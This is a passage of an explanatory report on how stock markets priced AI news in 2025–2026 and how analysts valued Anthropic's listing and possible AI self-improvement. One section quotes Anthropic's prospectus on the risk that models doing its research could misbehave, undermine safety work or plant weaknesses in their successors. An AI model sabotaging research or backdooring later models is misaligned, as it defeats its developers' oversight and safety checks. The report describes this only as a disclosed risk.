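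The timing makes the fall harder to interpret precisely. DeepSeek had published the training cost in December and R1 a week before the fall. Over the weekend its app became the most downloaded in Apple's American store, so investors may have been reacting to the sudden attention. President Trump had also threatened Colombia with tariffs that Sunday, though that can't explain why chip and power companies fell so much further than others. Nvidia regained almost 9% the next day, and by July it was worth more than before the fall.

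### Software companies in early 2026

A year later, investors sold shares in companies that AI might replace. On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plugins that adapted its Cowork assistant to particular jobs, including legal work. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16%, and shares in its competitor RELX fell about 14%. A group of American software shares that Goldman Sachs tracks fell 6%. Software, data and investment companies together lost about $285 billion in market value that day.

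Shares of lenders to software companies fell too. Nvidia's shares lost about 3%, so investors weren't simply moving money from companies that AI threatens to companies that supply it. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which contains many banks and industrial companies, closed above 50,000 for the first time that Friday.

The plugins contained instructions and connections to other software but no new model, so they provided little evidence of how quickly AI was improving. They did make it easier to imagine AI companies competing directly with established software companies. Software shares had already fallen on other news, with Microsoft, SAP and ServiceNow each dropping by about 10% or more on 29 January after reporting their results.

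A small change in beliefs can cause a large fall in these shares. Suppose a company's dividends grow by 6% a year and investors discount them at 10%, so a share costs 25 times its dividend. If investors then see an additional 0.8% chance each year that AI wipes out the business, the discount rate effectively rises to 10.8% and the price falls by about 17%. A change that small could explain the fall in Thomson Reuters shares, and investors could have changed their beliefs this way while still expecting AI to improve at the same pace as before.

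### The day METR published its report

Much more direct news about acceleration came on 5 November 2026, when METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. American shares had their worst day since April 2025 that same day.

The size of the fall comes from three reports. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Was Down 3.6% in 10:10 a.m. ET Snapshot* (2026) has the morning figures, Global News' *AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling and erases midterm rally gains* those for midday, and Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) those for the close:

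| New York time | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Dow Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 a.m. | −3.6% | −2.0% | −0.9% |
| 12:26 p.m. | −4.7% | −3.5% | −2.7% |
| Close | −5.5% | −4.4% | −3.4% |

METR's report has a date but no time. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) is timestamped 3:15 p.m., less than an hour before the market closed. About two thirds of the Nasdaq's fall had happened by 10:10 a.m., forty minutes after the market opened. AI shares had started falling the day before, when Nvidia lost 3.2% while the S&P 500 had its best day in three months.

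The midterm elections gave investors another reason to sell. Democrats had won on the Tuesday, and their new governors might pause data centre construction. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) cites the bank UBS's estimate that such pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028 at risk. Investors were also worried about borrowing costs, as they had been during the October sell-off. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Wall Street Has AI-Induced Bloodbath As Exchange Has Worst Day Of Year* (2026) adds that the chip companies Qualcomm and Arm had published disappointing news.

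The losers fit the election explanation well. AMD fell 17%, Nvidia 9% and GE Vernova, which makes equipment for power stations, more than 7%. The few large winners, such as the advertising company AppLovin, had reported good results.

Amazon and Alphabet fell by 2.2%, half as much as the S&P 500. Both own stakes in Anthropic, so they might have benefited from METR's report. But they had also held up well on the Wednesday, before the report came out. Their shares may also have fallen less because they already have many data centres, which would become more valuable if governments made new ones harder to build.

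METR's report could still have had a large effect that the other news concealed. Suppose investors had given a take-off a 10% chance and thought it would triple Nvidia's value. If the report raised that chance to 15%, Nvidia's price should have risen by 8%. It actually fell by 9%, so the rest of the day's news would have had to lower it by about 16%, which is close to AMD's fall. If a take-off would raise Nvidia's value by only 20%, the same change in beliefs would lift the price by 1%, too little to notice even on a quiet day.

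Share price movements over the following days were inconclusive. On the Friday the Nasdaq rose by 1.1%, and The Straits Times' *Nasdaq rebounds but posts fourth straight weekly decline* quotes a strategist who called the earlier selling "a little bit of a knee-jerk reaction". By 12 November the index was 4% above its close on the day of the report. Forecasters were moving their dates years earlier that week, so one might expect a rise, but changing news about oil, interest rates and the war with Iran was moving the whole market. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/12/2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell by as much as 14% when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, while other AI chip companies rose.

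Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% on 18 November even though its profit, revenue and forecast all beat analysts' expectations, according to WFTV's *A fifth straight drop for the S&P 500 drags Wall Street*. Pástor and Veronesi's theory predicts that shares will fall despite good profits as adoption approaches. But doubts about Nvidia's future without Huang could explain the fall just as well.

Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, which offered a rough test of Chen's theory. If investors buy listed AI shares because they can't buy shares in private AI companies, the price of those listed shares should fall once investors can buy Anthropic. Anthropic's shares did well and other AI shares fell, as the theory predicts. But La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) reports that shares of more than 90% of S&P 500 companies fell that day, and most of those companies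 had never been a way to invest in AI.

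## How do investors and analysts put a value on possible self-improvement?

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sells little besides AI, and its plans depend on using AI to build better AI, so its share price should reflect beliefs about acceleration more directly than Nvidia's or Alphabet's. But to infer those beliefs from the price, an investor has to know what Anthropic would be worth with and without acceleration.

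### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus, the description of its business and risks that a company must file before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic uses "closing the loop" to mean having each version of Claude help build the next. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Claude already helps with experiments, training data preparation, safety audits and programming. Anthropic credits the loop with better "compute multipliers", its term for advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources (the software gains in the growth equation).

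thezvi, who read the filing closely, concludes that closing the loop is the core business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that from July through September its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic doesn't define a contribution, and it warns that no third party has verified several of its operating figures. The 45-fold increase is also a poor measure of overall progress, which METR thinks is only about twice as fast as before.

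Anthropic lists the same loop among its risks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage on models that "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If those models misbehaved, they could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in their successors. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company adds that such flaws could be hard to find and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate.

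In early November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie* reports that Anthropic thinks AI could automate research on a massive scale as early as 2027. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic had not judged any current model to be past the threshold, but admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice a significant acceleration and might be slow again. The company also didn't expect that Claude could safely design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

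American law makes a company liable if its prospectus misleads investors, including by leaving out something important. A long list of warnings is an easy way to guard against lawsuits, so a risk's inclusion in the filing is weak evidence that it is likely. The amendment is more informative because it is specific. A lawyer who only wanted protection could have written that AI might accelerate research at some point, without adding that the company's own estimates put it close to a defined line.

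### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic rents most of its computing power. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 2029. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* totals the contracts with named suppliers in the October filing at about $637 billion.

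Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Trims His Anthropic IPO View* puts Anthropic's total spending commitments higher, at $895.4 billion, with some running to 2045. Nearly half is due by December 2030, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026.

Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, the next year's commitments alone would use up all of it. Anthropic also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and expected another $104.8 billion from the listing and a private share sale, but the contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

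### The listing

Anthropic first planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, then raised the price to $83. Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?* gives the prices for the first day, and Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share* reports a fall of nearly 9% on the second. The offer price valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion, which gives these approximate values:

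| | Share price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November or earlier | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.76 trillion |
| Close, 20 November | about $89 | $1.6 trillion |

The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any listing so far. Investors who bought at the offer price gained 17% on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell more than 2%, but those who bought at the opening price had lost about a fifth of their money by the next evening. Anthropic's models didn't change in those two days, and no news about its research explains the $400 billion swing in its market value.

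Expectations had been higher in the autumn. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that in early September, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading at about 60%. By early November, some institutional investors were advising Anthropic to aim for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion. They cited unsteady markets, political opposition to data centres and doubts about when AI spending would pay off.

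The threshold warning and METR's report came out in the same weeks, so the expected valuation fell while the public evidence for acceleration grew stronger. Investors probably cared more about customers than about this evidence. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter but only about 45% in the third, when OpenAI gained market share and some businesses moved to cheaper models.

### How analysts get from revenue to a price

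Most analysts forecast a company's revenue and its operating margin, the share of revenue left as profit after operating costs. They subtract the investment needed to grow and discount the remaining cash to its value today. Since nobody can forecast every future year, they stop after five or ten and use one number, the terminal value, for all the years after that.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, published the most detailed valuation. He assumes that Anthropic's revenue will reach $1 trillion in 2036. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains how he gets the margin. He expects three quarters of revenue to come from premium models with a margin near 40% and the rest from cheaper ones with about 10%:

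0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5%

He then subtracts five percentage points for the cost of regulation, which leaves 27.5%, or $275 billion of operating profit in 2036. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* gives his discount rate as 9.74% a year.

Most of the company's estimated value would come from profits after 2036, according to a rough calculation. If tax takes a quarter of the profit and buyers in 2036 pay 15 times what is left, the company will be worth about $3.1 trillion then, or $1.2 trillion today after discounting over ten years. Damodaran's own first estimate for the whole company was $1.475 trillion. Forecasters who think AI will transform the economy before 2036 should find the later profits very hard to estimate.

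He also valued the company in two other cases. If revenue reaches only $200 billion and computing stays expensive, the company is worth minus $373 billion and doesn't survive, though its shareholders can't lose more than they paid. If revenue reaches $1.5 trillion with a 40% margin, it is worth $4.04 trillion.

Morningstar's *Anthropic IPO* values the shares at $92, assuming revenue grows 47% a year to almost $360 billion in 2031. Its optimistic case, with growth above 60%, gives $188, and its pessimistic case, with growth of 22%, gives $25. Morningstar's ratios of value to sales imply about $130 billion of sales in 2027 in both the central and optimistic cases. The optimistic value is twice the central one entirely because of what it assumes about the years after 2027, which no result from the next year could confirm.

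Several brokers are more optimistic. The German survey *Anthropic Aktie* collects their assumptions:

| Analyst | Revenue | Long-run operating margin | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran | $1 trillion in 2036 | 27.5%, later reduced | $77 |
| Morningstar | Almost $360 billion in 2031 | not given | $92 |
| New Street Research | About $500 billion in 2030 | Around 15% | $105 |
| Needham | Growth above 150% in 2027 | Above 35% | $150 |
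| Melius Research | About $430 billion in 2029 | Above 30% | $155 within two years |

New Street forecasts more revenue for Anthropic than Melius does, though for a year later, but puts a much lower price on the company. New Street's 15% margin on $500 billion of sales leaves $75 billion of operating profit, while Melius's 30% margin on $430 billion leaves $129 billion. The two firms disagree mostly about how much of its revenue Anthropic can keep given competition and what chip suppliers charge. Faster AI progress could raise or lower that share.

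Needham's target is about 18 times its forecast of 2027 sales. Needham compares Anthropic with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and estimates that AI could take on a tenth of a global labour market worth $56 trillion. This forecast of AI companies' sales is ambitious, but it doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own development.

### Does anyone model self-improvement?

Several analysts mention self-improvement, but none of the published assumptions includes a probability that AI research will speed itself up, or an estimate of how fast progress would be if it did.

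Morningstar counts Anthropic's growing ability to use its models to improve the next ones among the advantages that protect the company from competitors. But Morningstar's scenarios depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI and whether larger models keep getting better. The broker Citizens, which has a price target of $125, cites Claude's part in building its successor as a reason to buy, along with more conventional reasons, such as the founders all having stayed.

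Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, comes closest to putting a value on self-improvement. She estimates that the cost of training AI falls by about 75% a year and thinks Anthropic can use this to stay ahead by keeping its best models to itself. She compares the potential lead over freely downloadable models to ten years of progress at the old pace of chips. If chips doubled in performance every two years, they improved 32-fold in ten. A 75% fall in cost is a fourfold gain each year, so AI would match that in two and a half years. This would be a very long lead, but a constant 75% annual fall is fast, steady progress rather than acceleration.

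Analysts can also include self-improvement in a valuation without noticing. Melius was struck that Anthropic's cost of serving its models had fallen from about $2 per dollar of revenue in 2024 to 14 cents. If Claude's work on software caused part of that fall, an analyst who extends the trend has already included some self-improvement, and adding a separate premium for it would count it twice.

Damodaran's revisions suggest that acceleration plays little part in his model. Between late October and the listing, he lowered his estimate from $1.475 trillion to about $1.35 trillion because of higher computing costs and more regulation. METR's report came out in the same period, but he doesn't appear to have changed his estimate in response. This is defensible, since faster research doesn't necessarily bring more profit, but it makes his $77 figure a poor measure of what he believes about AI progress.

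### A two-scenario valuation

An investor who wants to include acceleration can treat the price as an average of two outcomes, where p is the probability of acceleration:

price = (1 − p) × value without acceleration + p × value with acceleration

Solving for p gives:

p = (price − value without) / (value with − value without)

Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading. If it would be worth $1 trillion without acceleration and $6 trillion with it, that valuation implies a probability of acceleration of 0.76 / 5, or about 15%. If acceleration would instead make it worth $12 trillion, the implied probability is 0.76 / 11, or about 7%. Two investors could therefore pay the same price even if one thinks acceleration is about twice as likely as the other does.

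The value without acceleration matters even more. This table uses the two figures above and some of the published estimates, although the analysts didn't intend any of them to exclude acceleration:

| Value without acceleration | p if acceleration makes it worth $6 trillion | p if $12 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion (Morningstar's pessimistic case) | 23% | 11% |
| $1 trillion | 15% | 7% |
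| $1.35 trillion (Damodaran) | 9% | 4% |
| $1.7 trillion (Morningstar's central case) | 1.4% | 0.6% |

Needham's $150 a share corresponds to about $2.7 trillion. An investor who accepts that figure as the ordinary outcome gets a negative probability, which means the shares looked cheap even without acceleration.

The values in the formula must be in today's money. If Anthropic would take five years to reach $6 trillion, that future value is worth $3.8 trillion today at Damodaran's discount rate, and the 15% rises to 27%.

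Investors and analysts must also allow for the chance that shareholders don't benefit from acceleration. Suppose acceleration would make the company worth $12 trillion, but there is an even chance that a government takeover or a disaster would leave shareholders with nothing. The expected value of their shares if AI progress accelerates is then $6 trillion, and p, the implied probability of acceleration, goes back up from 7% to 15%. A high share price can therefore reflect either a small chance of acceleration that shareholders profit from or a larger chance of acceleration that often wipes them out.

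Investors may also value a dollar differently depending on whether AI progress accelerates. If acceleration made everyone rich, so that an extra dollar mattered half as much, the $6 trillion case would imply a probability of 38%. If a dollar mattered three times as much, roughly as in Chen's model, where households lose income to the owners of AI, the same case would imply 4.5%.

The ambiguity remains even if we watch how the price reacts to news. Suppose a new report raises every investor's probability by a third. Investors who expect $6 trillion would go from 15% to 20%, and those who expect $12 trillion would go from 7% to a little over 9%. The price should rise by about 14% in either case.

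The bond market may help estimate the chance that Anthropic fails. thezvi reports that its junior debt seems to yield around 8.5%, about 3.5 percentage points more than US government bonds. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that gap would compensate them for a default risk of about 6% a year, or about a quarter over five years. This estimate is probably too high, because lenders also demand extra yield for bearing risk. But if the shares have a one-in-four chance of becoming worthless and are otherwise worth Damodaran's $1.35 trillion, their expected value is about $1 trillion. The $1 trillion in the example therefore isn't unreasonably low for a company without acceleration.

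The value of possible self-improvement remains a judgement, and defensible answers range from about zero to well above a third. The listing price is compatible with most of the views forecasters hold about acceleration over the next few years, but not with a widespread conviction that acceleration is imminent and that shareholders will keep the gains.

### Small probabilities and large budgets

Even a small chance of acceleration can justify a great deal of spending, so a company that commits itself to building a data centre may not think acceleration is likely. Suppose $100 billion of computing power would bring in $90 billion under the old trend and $500 billion after acceleration, both in today's money. The investment breaks even if the probability of acceleration is only 10 / 410, or 2.4%. A company that fears losing to its rivals might spend the money at an even lower probability.

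One company's optimism can also lead others to invest when it signs contracts with them. Anthropic has promised about $111 billion to Google's cloud business, most of which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Alphabet, Google's parent, can then expand its data centres because a customer has signed, without taking any view on self-improvement. Alphabet also stands to gain from Anthropic's success because it is a large shareholder, as is Amazon, according to Morningstar's *What the Anthropic IPO Means for Client Portfolios*. Some of the big technology companies' heavy borrowing therefore rests on the plans of the same few laboratories, so it should not be treated as a set of independent judgements about AI. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* similarly says that the commitments across chips, power and data centres are based on the assumption that AI developers can sell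 intelligence at attractive returns.

Some funds base their investments on an explicit view of how AI progress could accelerate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that automated AI research could compress a decade of software progress into a year or less. He then founded an investment firm of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025 and invested heavily in companies that supply chips, power and buildings for AI.

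Such a fund earns money if AI companies spend a lot, whether or not AI ever speeds up their research. It could also lose money if the thesis came true through software that needs fewer chips, as the fall in chip and power shares after DeepSeek's release suggests. So its returns are better evidence about the construction boom than about an intelligence explosion.

### Can optimism pay for the progress it predicts?

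If investors expect rapid progress, they pay more for AI shares. AI companies can then raise more money, buy more computing power and hire more researchers, which produces better models and seems to prove the investors right. Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, and it spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. The $104.8 billion it raised in November would cover almost six years of computing at that rate, but only a year and a half of the spending it has promised next.

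To gauge the strength of this loop, suppose optimism had raised the offer price by 10%. The same number of shares would have brought in another $8 billion, enough to increase the next year's committed spending by about 12%. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, doubling training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points on the ECI. If all the extra money went into training, a 12% increase would add 0.7 points, or two and a half weeks of progress at the industry's usual 15 points a year. This gain would happen only once, and only if there were spare chips to buy. Doubling the offer price would have added about four months of progress.

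The effect on the share price is correspondingly modest. Take the case in which acceleration would add $5 trillion to the company's value, and suppose that each extra $1 trillion of market value pays for enough computing to raise the probability of acceleration by one percentage point. If optimism raises the market value by $1 trillion, the higher probability justifies 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, of that rise. After all the rounds of feedback, an initial rise of $100 billion becomes about $105 billion. For the rise to be fully justified in this way, each extra $1 trillion would have to raise the probability by 20 percentage points, which seems far too much for one company that already has more cash than it can quickly spend on chips.

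The financial loop has been more important for the industry as a whole. Growing computing power accounts for much of AI's progress so far, and companies could not have bought that much without investors who expected a return. The loop can sustain the old trend for years even if AI does not contribute to the research.

The listing also makes the causes of acceleration harder to separate. METR could rule out computing power as the explanation for Anthropic's faster progress up to October, but it may not be able to do so after the listing. If Anthropic spends its new money quickly and its models improve faster in 2027, observers will have to work out how much of the gain came from Claude's research and how much from the extra spending.

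### When the loop runs backwards

A revenue shortfall can also compound. Damodaran thinks the trillion-dollar revenue target is the most fragile part of his valuation of Anthropic, and he counts the company's computing contracts as nearly $500 billion of debt. If Anthropic misses the target, its margins shrink, hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of reserved computing power could sit idle, and it becomes more likely to default. Its suppliers, which are already building to meet its expected demand, would lose revenue.

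If growth slowed to Morningstar's pessimistic rate, Anthropic's sales would not cover the roughly $440 billion it has promised to spend by the end of 2030. Morningstar's central forecast implies sales of about $52 billion in 2026. If sales then grew 47% a year, they would total about $600 billion from 2027 to 2030. At the pessimistic rate of 22%, they would total about $350 billion. Anthropic would have to cover the difference, along with salaries and other expenses, from its savings or from new investors who had just seen its growth slow. Some of the contracts might cost less in that case, because the pessimistic scenario also assumes that part of the planned capacity is never built.

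Alphabet and Amazon would lose money both as shareholders and as suppliers of computing. They might respond by building fewer data centers, which would raise the cost of computing for every other laboratory. The October sell-off, in which both technology shares and CoreWeave's bonds fell, was a smaller example of such losses.

If investors lost interest in AI, AI progress would react much more slowly than share prices. Long contracts oblige Anthropic to keep paying for computing power, and finished data centres can still be used after their owners go bankrupt. Surviving laboratories might even rent chips cheaply for a while after a crash. So a fall in AI shares in 2027 would give forecasters little reason to expect worse models that year, though it would suggest fewer data centres in 2029 or 2030.

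### Who benefits from the forecasts?

The companies that know most about acceleration also have products to sell. Infobae cites the observation that the 90% figure is also an advertisement for Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to other companies' engineers. When Anthropic published its June essay on AI that builds itself, Fortune (2026) noted that the company was preparing to go public while urging the whole industry to pause. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long called this "doom marketing", meaning that it praises a product by describing how dangerous it is.

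thezvi accuses Anthropic of nearly the opposite. He finds that the prospectus plays down the danger and treats existential risk only briefly, so that the company can sound as normal as possible. Both accusations can be true, because warnings that impress customers may frighten shareholders. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money to build more autonomous AI even though it admits that safety may not keep up.

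Analysts also have conflicts of interest. Banks that help sell a company's shares tend to recommend them, and 22 banks helped sell Anthropic's. This conflict was weaker at first because those banks are not allowed to publish their own research until a waiting period ends, so all the early estimates came from other firms. But brokers still earn money when clients trade, and clients trade more when told a company could be the next Amazon than when told its shares are worth 5% less than the market price.

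Damodaran's $77 was close to the $83 the banks had chosen, and he said, "It terrifies me that I'm so close to a banker's price." The closeness offers limited reassurance because he had to guess revenue a decade ahead, and it is hard to do that without being influenced by figures already in circulation. Before he published, press reports had put the likely valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If analysts rely on the expected price and buyers then rely on the analysts, several estimates near $1.5 trillion provide much less evidence than they would if each had been made independently.
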